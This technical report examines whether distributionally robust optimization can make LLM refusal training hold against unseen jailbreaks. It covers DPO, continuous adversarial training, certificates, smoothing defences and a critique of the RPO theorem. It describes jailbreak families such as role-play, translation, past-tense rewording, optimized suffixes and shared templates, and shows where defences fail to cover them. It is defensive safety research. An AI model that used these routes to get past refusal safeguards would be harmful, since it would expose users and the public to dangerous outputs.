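# Distributionally robust optimization for refusal training against unseen jailbreaks

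## Refusal training, jailbreaks and training for the worst case

Refusal training fine-tunes a large language model to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned to write from a very large body of text and trains it further on a fairly small set of examples. Refusal training works well on requests that resemble the training examples, but it often fails against a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

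Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method from operations research and statistics for making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, a measure of error, over the available examples. DRO lowers the largest average loss over a set of distributions that the model might face. In refusal training, it might provide a guarantee that covers jailbreaks nobody has collected yet. This report examines whether any such set can include those jailbreaks, and how many harmless requests the model will refuse as a result.

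### Teaching a model to refuse

Refusal training uses a list of prompts paired with answers. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless prompts with helpful answers. Most of the harmless prompts came from a general collection of instructions, but 200 came from XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, like "how do I kill a Python process". Without these look-alikes, a model can do well in training by refusing any prompt that contains certain words.

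The simplest way to use such a list is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A language model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to any complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. For a harmful prompt $x$ with refusal $y_r$, SFT minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$, which is near zero when the refusal is almost certain and grows without limit as its probability approaches zero.

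Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses a harmful answer $y_h$ to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a shortcut. The usual procedure had been to train a separate reward model on human judgments and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO puts the preference straight into the language model's own loss:

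$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_r) - g(y_h)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $g(y)$ is how much the log-probability of answer $y$ has risen since then. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets the scale. The term in square brackets measures how much more the refusal's log-probability has risen than the harmful answer's. Each update pushes the refusal's probability up and the harmful answer's down, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

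DPO may be poorly suited to training refusals. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, point out that its loss depends only on the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer. Once that margin is large, the gradient shrinks, even if the refusal is still not very probable in absolute terms. The loss also doesn't penalize answers outside the pair. They instead train the refusal with SFT and penalize the harmful answer separately.

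Both methods need something to keep the model from refusing harmless prompts. Zhao and colleagues add an ordinary SFT loss on harmless prompts and set its relative weight with a single number between 0 and 1. As early as 2023, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* reported that adding some safety examples reduced harmful answers with little loss of general quality, but adding too many made the models refuse the harmless prompts in XSTest.

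### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, in which the model's answer changes with the surface form of the prompt even though the harmful intent stays the same. In the paper's experiments, models trained by SFT on a fixed set of answers tended to memorize the surface forms in the training data, which would be consistent with their failing on a new wording.

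An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that alter the request in the same way, such as through role-play, translation, or a suffix of odd-looking characters found by an optimization program. An unseen attack family has no examples in the training data, but it may be simple. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that a model may refuse an elaborate optimized attack but comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense.

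However, a defence can work against jailbreak families that were absent from its training. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. It rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when its harmful training examples were only plain requests, and 96.58% when human-written jailbreaks and optimized suffixes were added. Researchers therefore have to test whether each defence generalizes from plain requests to disguised ones.

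The usual measure in such tests is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, usually as judged by another language model. ASR depends heavily on the kind of attack. A fixed benchmark uses the same prompts on every model, while an adaptive attack is chosen or optimized against the finished, defended model. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) measured both on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With the strongest defence, ASR was 9.7% on the fixed prompts and 45.0% against an attacker with ten attempts per request.

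Their defences rewrite prompts and check answers but don't change the model's weights, so these figures don't show how well refusal training works. The lesson about measurement still applies to it, though. Much of the rise came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR means little without the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Bayoumi and colleagues also measured over-refusal, using the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Their strongest defence raised it from 9.6% to 19.6%.

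### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let $z$ stand for one training example (a prompt with its answers), $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the model's loss on it, and $P$ for the training distribution, which normally gives every example equal weight. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. DRO solves

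$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, D(Q,P) \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

The supremum, $\sup$, is in effect the largest value the average can reach. $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $\varepsilon$ is the radius. The ambiguity set is centred on the nominal distribution $P$ and contains every distribution $Q$ within that radius of it. The robust risk is the largest average loss over the set. If the radius is zero and $D$ is zero only for identical distributions, the set contains only $P$ and DRO reduces to ERM.

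Suppose that role-play prompts make up 90% of the attacks in a training set, translations 9% and optimized suffixes 1%, and that training could produce either of two models:

| Attack family | Share of the data | Loss, model A | Loss, model B | Share in a shifted mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 90% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 81% |
| Translation | 9% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9% |
| Optimized suffixes | 1% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 10% |

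Model A's average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.155. This average is low, so anyone who watches only the average will miss the high loss on suffixes. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the refusal's probability, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%. Model B halves the loss on suffixes but slightly increases the loss on role-play. Its average is 0.163, so ERM selects model A.

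Suppose the ambiguity set contains every mixture in which suffixes make up between 1% and 10% of the total, with any increase taken from role-play's share. The worst mixture for both models is in the last column, where model A has an average loss of 0.326 and model B has 0.242, so DRO selects model B. If the mixture never changes, model B's loss is 0.008 higher than model A's.

The worst case depends on which distributions the set contains. Designers can build the set by reweighting their examples, by replacing prompts with nearby ones, or by mixing known families or the output of a text generator. In the example above, a fourth family that nobody collected has a share of zero in every mixture, so it doesn't affect the worst case.

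Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) began with an inventory problem. A merchant has to buy stock before knowing the demand for it, and may know only the mean and variance of that demand. In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf, in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, looked for the order size that does best under the least favourable demand distribution with that mean and variance.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), places DRO between stochastic programming and robust optimization. Stochastic programming optimizes the average outcome under a single distribution and can perform badly if that distribution is wrong. Robust optimization plans for the single worst outcome and is often too cautious to be useful. DRO optimizes the average outcome under the worst distribution in a chosen set.

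Investors face a similar difficulty to Scarf's merchant. *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems* (Delage and Ye, 2010) allowed for error in the mean and covariance that an investor estimates from past returns. Portfolios chosen with its method performed better on the true distribution of daily returns. Early ambiguity sets like these were defined by means and variances, which very different distributions can share. Sets of distributions within an adjustable radius of the observed data, as in the formula above, became prominent in the 2010s.

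Distributionally robust optimization appeals to people who defend language models because they have a record of past prompts and good reason to expect future prompts to differ. The formula also takes the supremum after $\theta$ is chosen, so the adversary can respond to the finished model, as an adaptive attacker does, but only with distributions inside the uncertainty set.

### Continuous adversarial training

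Adversarial training brought worst-case training to language models before DRO did. It searches for the most damaging alteration of each training example and trains the model on the altered version. For a language model, the obvious alteration is a jailbreak written as text, and R2D2, a method from 2024, searches for adversarial suffixes during training.

Searching for adversarial suffixes takes a lot of compute because text comes in discrete tokens, and the number of possible suffixes grows exponentially with their length. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) says this search is what limits the efficiency of this kind of adversarial training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that R2D2 takes 2,565 forward passes through the model to produce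 one adversarial example.

Their own method, CAT, skips the text. A language model begins by turning each token into an embedding, a long vector of numbers, and a program can nudge a vector in whatever direction does the most damage. This is continuous adversarial training, and one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a harmful prompt $x$ with a refusal $y_r$ and a harmful answer $y_h$, and look up the embeddings of the prompt's tokens.
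2. Add a small perturbation $\delta$ to the embeddings and adjust it over ten gradient steps so that the harmful answer becomes more probable. The perturbation of each token must stay within a fixed bound, which Xhonneux and colleagues set at 5 to 10% of the average size of an embedding.
3. Hold $\delta$ still and update the model so that, on the perturbed prompt, the refusal becomes more probable and the harmful answer less so.
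4. In the same update, train on ordinary harmless conversations, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

Leaving aside some cut-offs that stop either half of step 3 from running away, the model minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_h \mid x+\delta) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x+\delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

On the same hardware, one update took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2.

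Training a model to resist perturbed embeddings mostly helped against real jailbreaks, even though these embeddings usually correspond to no text that anyone could type. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 40% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT. But PAIR still succeeded often against two other models trained with CAT. When Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same data without the perturbations, it became no more robust, which suggests that the robustness comes from the perturbations.

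They also found that R2D2 had overfit in a way that benchmarks had not detected. The model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the request was more polite, apparently because the harmful training prompts were also phrased as commands.

CAPO, a variant from the same paper, replaces the loss in step 3 with a relative of DPO. This loss keeps the model close to its original version, so CAPO doesn't need the harmless conversations in step 4. *MixAT* (2025), another variant, changes the starting point of step 2. It rewrites many of the harmful prompts as persuasive paraphrases and then perturbs the paraphrases' embeddings, so training covers regions of embedding space that small perturbations of the original prompts would not reach.

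When Zephyr-7B was trained with CAT, at least one of the tested attacks succeeded for 70% of requests, compared with 15% when it was trained with MixAT. MixAT also caused less over-refusal, scoring 74.0% on harmless XSTest prompts compared with 50.8% for CAT. It still over-refused much more than the model with no defence, which scored 98.8%.

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all search for the worst case around each prompt and then take a plain average across prompts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, object that this average can give too little weight to rare examples with a high loss, like the suffixes in the table above. Hu and colleagues see the list of prompts itself as the weakness. A few hundred or a few thousand prompts are a small sample of what people can write, so a request in the past tense may lie outside the neighbourhood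 of every prompt, however thoroughly training covers those neighbourhoods.

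## What a robustness guarantee promises and what it assumes

The guarantee that DRO offers follows directly from its definition. Write $R(\theta)$ for the robust risk and $Q$ for the deployment distribution, the distribution of prompts that the model meets after release. If $Q$ belongs to the ambiguity set, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; z)] \;\le\; R(\theta)$$

because no member of a set can exceed the largest one. In the example with three attack families, model B's average loss therefore stays at or below 0.242 for every mixture in the set.

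The inequality holds for any parameters, not only those DRO would choose. Kuhn and colleagues give the statistical version. If a set built from a random sample has at least a 95% chance of containing the true distribution, then there is at least a 95% chance that the robust risk is an upper bound on the true average loss for every possible decision at once. A developer can therefore train a model by any method and compute a certificate for it afterwards, though training with DRO makes the certified bound smaller.

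For refusal training, the certificate is useful only if four conditions hold. The distribution of new attacks has to lie in the set. Someone has to compute the robust risk of a neural network, or at least an upper bound on it. The result has to remain valid even though the set is centred on a finite sample. And a low loss has to mean few harmful answers.

### Whether new attacks lie in the set

The 95% confidence level in the statistical version applies to the distribution that produced the training data. With enough independent samples from that distribution, a statistician can show that a set of a given radius probably contains it. A new attack family comes from a different distribution, and the statistician can't tell from samples of the old families how far away that distribution is.

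In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish between overfitting, where the sample differs from the distribution it was drawn from, and distribution shift, where the deployment distribution differs from that source. Their examples of shift include malicious actors who deliberately change the data. DRO can address both problems with the same formula, but only its guarantee against overfitting comes with a confidence level. To apply the guarantee to a new attack distribution, we have to assume that attackers will stay within the set of distributions DRO optimizes over.

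A larger radius doesn't always make that assumption safer. Dong (2026) points out in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that the ambiguity set, "not only its radius", determines which shifts the model is protected against. Even a set of all mixtures of the known families leaves out a new family.

A certificate can still limit total ASR when some attacks come from outside the set. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of attacks comes from outside, the rest follow a distribution inside the set, and the certificate limits ASR on the rest to $b$. Total ASR is then at most $(1-\lambda)b + \lambda$. If $b$ is 5% and a fifth of attacks come from a new family outside the set, the limit is 24%. However, nobody knows $\lambda$ in advance, and attackers can raise it whenever they like.

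### Computing the worst case from a finite sample

The certificate holds for whatever parameters training ends with, even though training a neural network rarely finds the best ones. But it is invalid if the search fails to find the worst distribution. The ten gradient steps in CAT, for instance, find a perturbation that does a lot of damage, but a longer search might find a worse one. Such a search gives a lower bound on the worst case, whereas a certificate needs an upper bound. Dong notes that the usual ways of scaling up robust DPO, such as working on small batches, solve only an approximate version of the worst-case problem.

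Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, derived an upper bound that a computer can evaluate for some neural networks. Their ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball, which contains every distribution that an adversary can reach by altering the examples at a limited average cost. They replace the limit with a price $\gamma$ per unit of cost and let the adversary alter each example $z_0$ to maximize the loss minus the price paid:

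$$R(\theta) \;\le\; \gamma\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{z_0 \sim P}\Big[\sup_{z}\,\big\{\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\big\}\Big]$$

Here $c(z, z_0)$ measures how large a change turns $z_0$ into $z$, and the inequality holds for every penalty weight on that change. If the loss is smooth and the penalty weight is high enough, the expression in braces has a single peak, and gradient steps reliably reach it. A low penalty weight allows larger changes, and the expression may then have many peaks. In that case, Sinha and colleagues say, their method becomes a heuristic like any other. They also prove that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose response has a sharp corner. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.

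The experiments used small networks. On images of handwritten digits, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training examples, and the method did well against alterations too small for a person to notice. It did worse than other heuristics against large ones. Strength against small alterations is a poor match for jailbreaks, since a role-play prompt may surround a one-line request with several hundred words.

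The bound also has to allow for the finite sample, so Sinha and colleagues add an error term that grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to training examples. With 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples, that square root is about 837, before multiplying by any constants. Sinha and colleagues concede that such bounds "may be too large" for security-critical uses, and they leave the term out when they plot their certificate against measured losses.

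Much of that error comes from requiring the bound to hold for all parameters at once. A developer with one finished model and some fresh examples can get a much tighter bound. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the sampling error from 1,000 independent examples below 0.04 with 95% confidence. But the fresh examples have to come from the distribution at the centre of the set, so the developer can't use them to estimate the loss on an attack family that nobody has collected.

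The centre of the ambiguity set may be wrong. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) separates three steps between clean data and deployment: contamination of the training data, sampling, and the shift between training and testing. A jailbreak mistakenly paired with a harmful answer as its preferred response is contamination, and DRO may increase the harm by giving that example extra weight. The radius has to cover both sampling error and the shift, so a radius just large enough for sampling error leaves no margin for new attacks.

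### From training loss to attack success

A bound on average loss becomes a bound on ASR through Markov's inequality. Suppose the loss is never negative and every successful attack costs the model at least $t$. The loss on any attack is then at least $t$ if the attack succeeds and at least 0 if it fails. Averaging over the attacks in $Q$ gives $t \times \text{ASR} \le \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]$, and therefore

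$$\text{ASR} \;\le\; \frac{R(\theta)}{t}$$

If the robust risk is $t$ or more, the right-hand side is 1 or more. The bound is then true but useless, because no success rate can exceed 1.

For the SFT loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$, $t$ depends on how the model chooses tokens. Suppose it always outputs the most probable next token. If it gives a harmful answer instead of the refusal $y_r$, then at the first token where the two differ, the answer's token was at least as probable as the refusal's. The refusal's token therefore had a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\log 2$, about 0.69. For the earlier table, this limits ASR to 47% for model A and 35% for model B.

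Most chatbots choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt is at most $1 - \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) = 1 - e^{-\ell}$. Averaging over prompts gives a limit of $1 - e^{-R}$ for a single attempt, or 21% for model B. If the attacker can send each prompt $k$ times, the limit becomes $1 - e^{-kR}$, which is 91% for model B after ten attempts.

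These figures make the method look better than it is, because the losses in the table are unusually low. A model that refuses in different words has a high loss on the listed refusal. If a listed refusal has 30 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 6.7. The Markov bound is then 9.7, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens doesn't change the bound, because $t$ shrinks by the same factor. Scoring only the first few tokens lowers the loss, but a model that begins with an apology and then complies would not be penalized, so $t$ would be zero.

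Other training losses have no usable $t$. The DPO loss doesn't penalize answers outside its pair, so it can be close to zero even when the model gives a harmful answer worded differently from the one in the pair. The CAT loss can be negative, but Markov's inequality requires a nonnegative loss. Harmless prompts in the mixture also loosen the bound. If half of the prompts in $Q$ are harmless, the limit on ASR among the harmful ones doubles.

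An evaluator could avoid these problems by using a different loss for the certificate than for training. If the loss is 1 when a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise, the robust risk is the worst-case ASR. This works well for a set that only reweights a fixed list of prompts, but not with the method of Sinha and colleagues, which needs a smooth loss, because this loss jumps from 0 to 1.

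### An attacker who has seen the model

A DRO certificate has an advantage against adaptive attacks because the adversary in its formula chooses a distribution after the model is fixed. Blanchet and colleagues contrast this with robust statistics, where corruption happens before the statistician tries to undo it. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) describes the DRO adversary as having full access to the trained model. The certificate covers every distribution in the set, so an attacker gains nothing by seeing the weights before choosing one of them.

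The radius limits only the adversary in the formula, so a real attacker can use a mixture outside the set. Someone who studies model B will find that its loss on suffixes is 1.0 and may send only suffixes. The average loss is then four times the certified figure. The certificate is still correct, because it covered only mixtures with at most 10% suffixes.

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) assumes an attacker who tries one jailbreak after another until something works, limited only by the maximum prompt length and the parts of the input that users can't edit. An ambiguity set based on those limits could include every distribution over prompts of permitted length, which would cover any such attacker. But it would also include the distribution that puts all its weight on the worst prompt. The robust risk would then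 be the loss on that prompt, and DRO would lose the averaging that distinguishes it from robust optimization.

### Average harm and the single working prompt

With any smaller set, the certificate limits only average harm, so individual prompts can still work every time. Suppose one jailbreak template always succeeds but makes up only one in 10,000 of the attacks in an evaluation, and every other attack fails. The attack success rate (ASR) is then 0.01%. If somebody posts the template online and half of all attackers copy it, ASR rises to 50%, although the model hasn't changed.

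Attackers share prompts that work. Zhou and colleagues tested a role-play template from Jailbreak Chat, a website for exchanging such prompts. The template succeeded on 79% of harmful requests to Vicuna-13B, an open model with no added defence. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, note that a single optimized string can work for several harmful requests and on several models.

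Jailbreaks differ from most of the shifts that DRO was designed for because jailbreakers copy successes, which moves the distribution towards whatever the model gets wrong. A merchant's customers, by contrast, don't change their habits to exploit errors in the demand forecast. A radius estimated from past changes in the mix of attacks may therefore be much too small after one popular post shares a jailbreak. A bound on average loss is also a poor fit for harms that a single answer can cause, such as the release of instructions that remain dangerous once anyone has them.

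Some defences offer guarantees for single prompts. Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added a suffix of up to $d$ tokens, one of the first $d$ shortened versions is the original request, so the system must reject the prompt if the filter recognizes that request as harmful. A filter based on Llama 2 recognized 92% of harmful prompts with no suffix, so the certified rate is also 92% against any suffix within the limit, however the attacker found it. With $d$ set to 20, the system accepted 97% of safe prompts. But if the added tokens can be scattered anywhere in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the number of checks grows as $n^d$.

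Smoothing defences instead run the model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and combine the results. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formally states the certificate for one of them, SmoothLLM. The certificate assumes that an attack always fails once $k$ or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change, and proposes a certificate that allows a small chance that the attack still succeeds. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, certify against a limited number of changed tokens, and cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. These certificates can also fail to cover unseen jailbreaks. A translation, for example, changes nearly every token of a request,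 so it lies outside any small limit on edits.

### The Robust Prompt Optimization guarantee

In one of the boldest claims in this area, Zhou and colleagues wrote that optimizing their objective is "guaranteed to improve robustness, even on unseen instructions and attacks". Their method, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), adds a 20-token defensive suffix after the user's text without changing the model's weights. It alternates between choosing the most damaging jailbreak from a small collection and swapping tokens in the suffix to make a refusal more likely. Like DRO, RPO trains against the worst case, but it optimizes a suffix instead of the model.

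Their theorem compares the attacker $\tau$ used in training with an unknown attacker $\zeta$. It assigns each answer a reward, which the proof takes to lie between 0 and 1, and treats one minus the reward as the success rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it claims,

$$\text{Diff}(\zeta) \;\ge\; \text{Diff}(\tau) - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2n}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}} + n\,p$$

$\text{Diff}(\tau)$ is the improvement against the known attacker on $n$ training requests, $\text{Diff}(\zeta)$ is the expected improvement against the unknown attacker on new requests, and $p$ is the probability that the unknown attacker is stronger on a given request. The square root accounts for the finite number of requests.

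The last term has the wrong sign for a guarantee of this kind. In the formula, a stronger unseen attacker gives a larger guaranteed improvement, but the accompanying text warns of the opposite. This happens because $\text{Diff}(\zeta)$ takes the reward of the *defended* model under the *known* attacker and subtracts the reward of the *undefended* model under the *unknown* attacker, so it never measures the defended model under the new attack.

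Suppose the defence raises the reward under known attacks from 0.5 to 0.9, and a new attack lowers the reward to 0.1 with or without the defence. The defence does not help against the new attack, but under the definition its improvement there is 0.8, twice the 0.4 for the known attacks.

The theorem also has smaller problems. The average of $n$ yes-or-no outcomes has expectation $p$, so the factor $n$ shouldn't be there. With the 25 requests that Zhou and colleagues used and $p$ at one half, the last term adds 12.5 to a difference in success rates that can't exceed 1. The theorem also assumes the worst-case problem is solved exactly, whereas RPO tries random token swaps for 500 steps. Its formula picks the best defence for each request separately, whereas RPO uses one suffix for all of them.

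A correct theorem would need an assumption about how the defended model behaves under the new attacker, for example that the model's reward is no lower than under the known attacker. This is the membership assumption again, and the proof contains no alternative to it.

In experiments on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, RPO cut the success rate of PAIR, one of the attacks used in training, from 50% to 6% against GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues also tested four attacks that RPO had not trained on, using HarmBench, a broader benchmark. Their success rates against GPT-4 fell by only 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, and the strongest attack fell from 37.6% to 35.8%. But PAIR also fell only slightly on HarmBench, from 33.8% to 31.2%, so the weak result may be due as much to unfamiliar requests as to unfamiliar attacks. RPO helped Vicuna-13B more, reducing the success rates of the same four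 attacks by 2.4 to 19.2 points.

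## Divergence balls: giving more weight to attacks already in the data

Whether an ambiguity set contains a new attack depends on how its designer measures the difference between two distributions. The f-divergences compare the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same prompt. A divergence ball is the set of all distributions within a given f-divergence of the training data. The adversary can shift weight within this ball towards the attacks the model handles worst, and the worst case is easy to compute. But most divergence balls exclude every attack that is missing from the data.

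### The adversary as a reweighter

Suppose example $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the training data and a share $q_i$ of the adversary's distribution. The ratio $q_i/p_i$ is the factor by which the adversary multiplies that example's weight. An f-divergence puts a cost on ratios that differ from 1:

$$D_f(Q,P) = \sum_i p_i\, f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the adversary as choosing a weight for each example. The weights must be nonnegative and average 1, and the average of $f$ over the weights must not exceed the radius. The function $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$, so leaving every weight at 1 gives a divergence of zero.

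Different choices of $f$ limit the adversary in different ways. Writing $s$ for the ratio, and using the same scaling as Kuhn and colleagues:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses $f(s) = s\log s - s + 1$. The sum then simplifies to $\sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$.
- Chi-squared divergence uses $f(s) = (s-1)^2$, which punishes large ratios much more heavily.
- Total variation uses $f(s) = \tfrac12\lvert s-1\rvert$. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.
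- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps each weight. Its $f$ is zero up to a cap of $1/\beta$ and infinite above it, so the radius plays no role. The worst case is the average loss over the worst fraction $\beta$ of the data. If $\beta$ is 10%, no example can count for more than ten times its usual weight.

### Deriving the worst case under KL

With thousands of examples, the adversary has thousands of weights to choose. For KL, the whole problem reduces to a search over one number. (The letter $\lambda$ stood for a share of attacks in the previous section. From here on it is a price.)

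Suppose the adversary pays $\lambda > 0$ for each unit of divergence. Any $Q$ in the ball has a divergence of at most $\varepsilon$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \lambda\varepsilon + \Big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\Big)$$

Next, find the $Q$ that makes the bracket as large as possible. Let $M = \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\ell/\lambda}]$, and define a distribution $Q^*$ with the shares

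$$q^*_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{M}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $\ell_i = \lambda\log(q^*_i/p_i) + \lambda\log M$. Put this into the bracket and it becomes

$$\lambda\log M - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q^*)$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The bracket is therefore at most $\lambda\log M$, with equality when $Q = Q^*$. So $\lambda\varepsilon + \lambda\log M$ is an upper bound on the robust risk for every positive $\lambda$.

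The best choice of $\lambda$ makes the bound exact. The slope of $\lambda\varepsilon + \lambda\log M$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $\varepsilon - \mathrm{KL}(Q^*,P)$. Where the slope is zero, $Q^*$ lies exactly on the edge of the ball, so the adversary may use it, and its average loss equals the bound. Hence

$$\sup_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon + \lambda\log \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}$$

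The right-hand side is the dual of the problem on the left. The derivation also gives the worst-case weights, which are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) credits this formula to a 2013 paper by Hu and Hong.

The multiplier $\lambda$ determines how strongly the weights favour examples with high losses. When $\lambda$ is large, $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ is close to 1 for every example, so the weights are nearly equal and $\lambda\log M$ is close to the plain average loss, as in ERM. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the example with the highest loss gets nearly all the weight, and $\lambda\log M$ approaches that loss. A larger radius leads to a smaller $\lambda$. If the radius is so large that the slope never reaches zero, the minimum lies at the limit $\lambda \to 0$, and the robust risk is the highest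 loss in the data.

Model A in the opening section's table has its highest loss on optimized suffixes, which make up 1% of the data. With a KL radius of 0.1, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.89, and the adversary weights each suffix more than eight times as heavily as each role-play prompt. The worst mixture is 79.9% role-play, 12.5% translation and 7.6% suffixes, which gives model A a robust risk of 0.294.

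Model B does better on suffixes, so its worst mixture is instead 76.4% role-play, 17.7% translation and 5.9% suffixes. Its robust risk is 0.240, so DRO selects model B, as it did with the hand-made set in the opening section, but this time nobody had to decide in advance which family might grow.

Zhang and colleagues use this dual in WARDEN, a method that reweights the examples in continuous adversarial training. The dual function is convex in $\lambda$, so bisection finds its minimum. They also subtract a small penalty, $\kappa$ times the divergence, from the adversary's objective. This replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda+\kappa$ everywhere except in the term $\lambda\varepsilon$, and prevents division by zero when $\lambda$ is zero. The penalized worst case can be lower than the true one, so a certificate must add $\kappa\varepsilon$ to restore a valid upper bound. Their experiments often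 set $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ both to 0.1, which makes the correction only 0.01.

### What other divergences do to the weights

Kuhn and colleagues give a dual that works for other choices of $f$ and has two numbers to optimize instead of one:

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\eta}\Big\{\eta + \lambda\varepsilon + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\}, \qquad f^*(t) = \sup_{s\ge 0}\,\{ts - f(s)\}$$

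This version covers sets that contain only reweightings of the data. The number $\eta$ is a reference level for the loss, and the slope of $f^*$ gives the worst-case weight of each example. For KL the slope is exponential, which gives the formula above. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), a study of decisions under uncertain beliefs, obtains the same exponential weights as a special case of a general dual.

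For chi-squared, the weight is $1 + (\ell-\eta)/(2\lambda)$, or zero where that expression is negative. Weights therefore rise in a straight line with the loss. As long as none of them hits zero, the robust risk has a simple form:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Var}_P[\ell]}$$

DRO with this divergence penalizes uneven losses. At a radius of 0.1, model A has a robust risk of 0.224, and suffixes make up 3.7% of the mixture.

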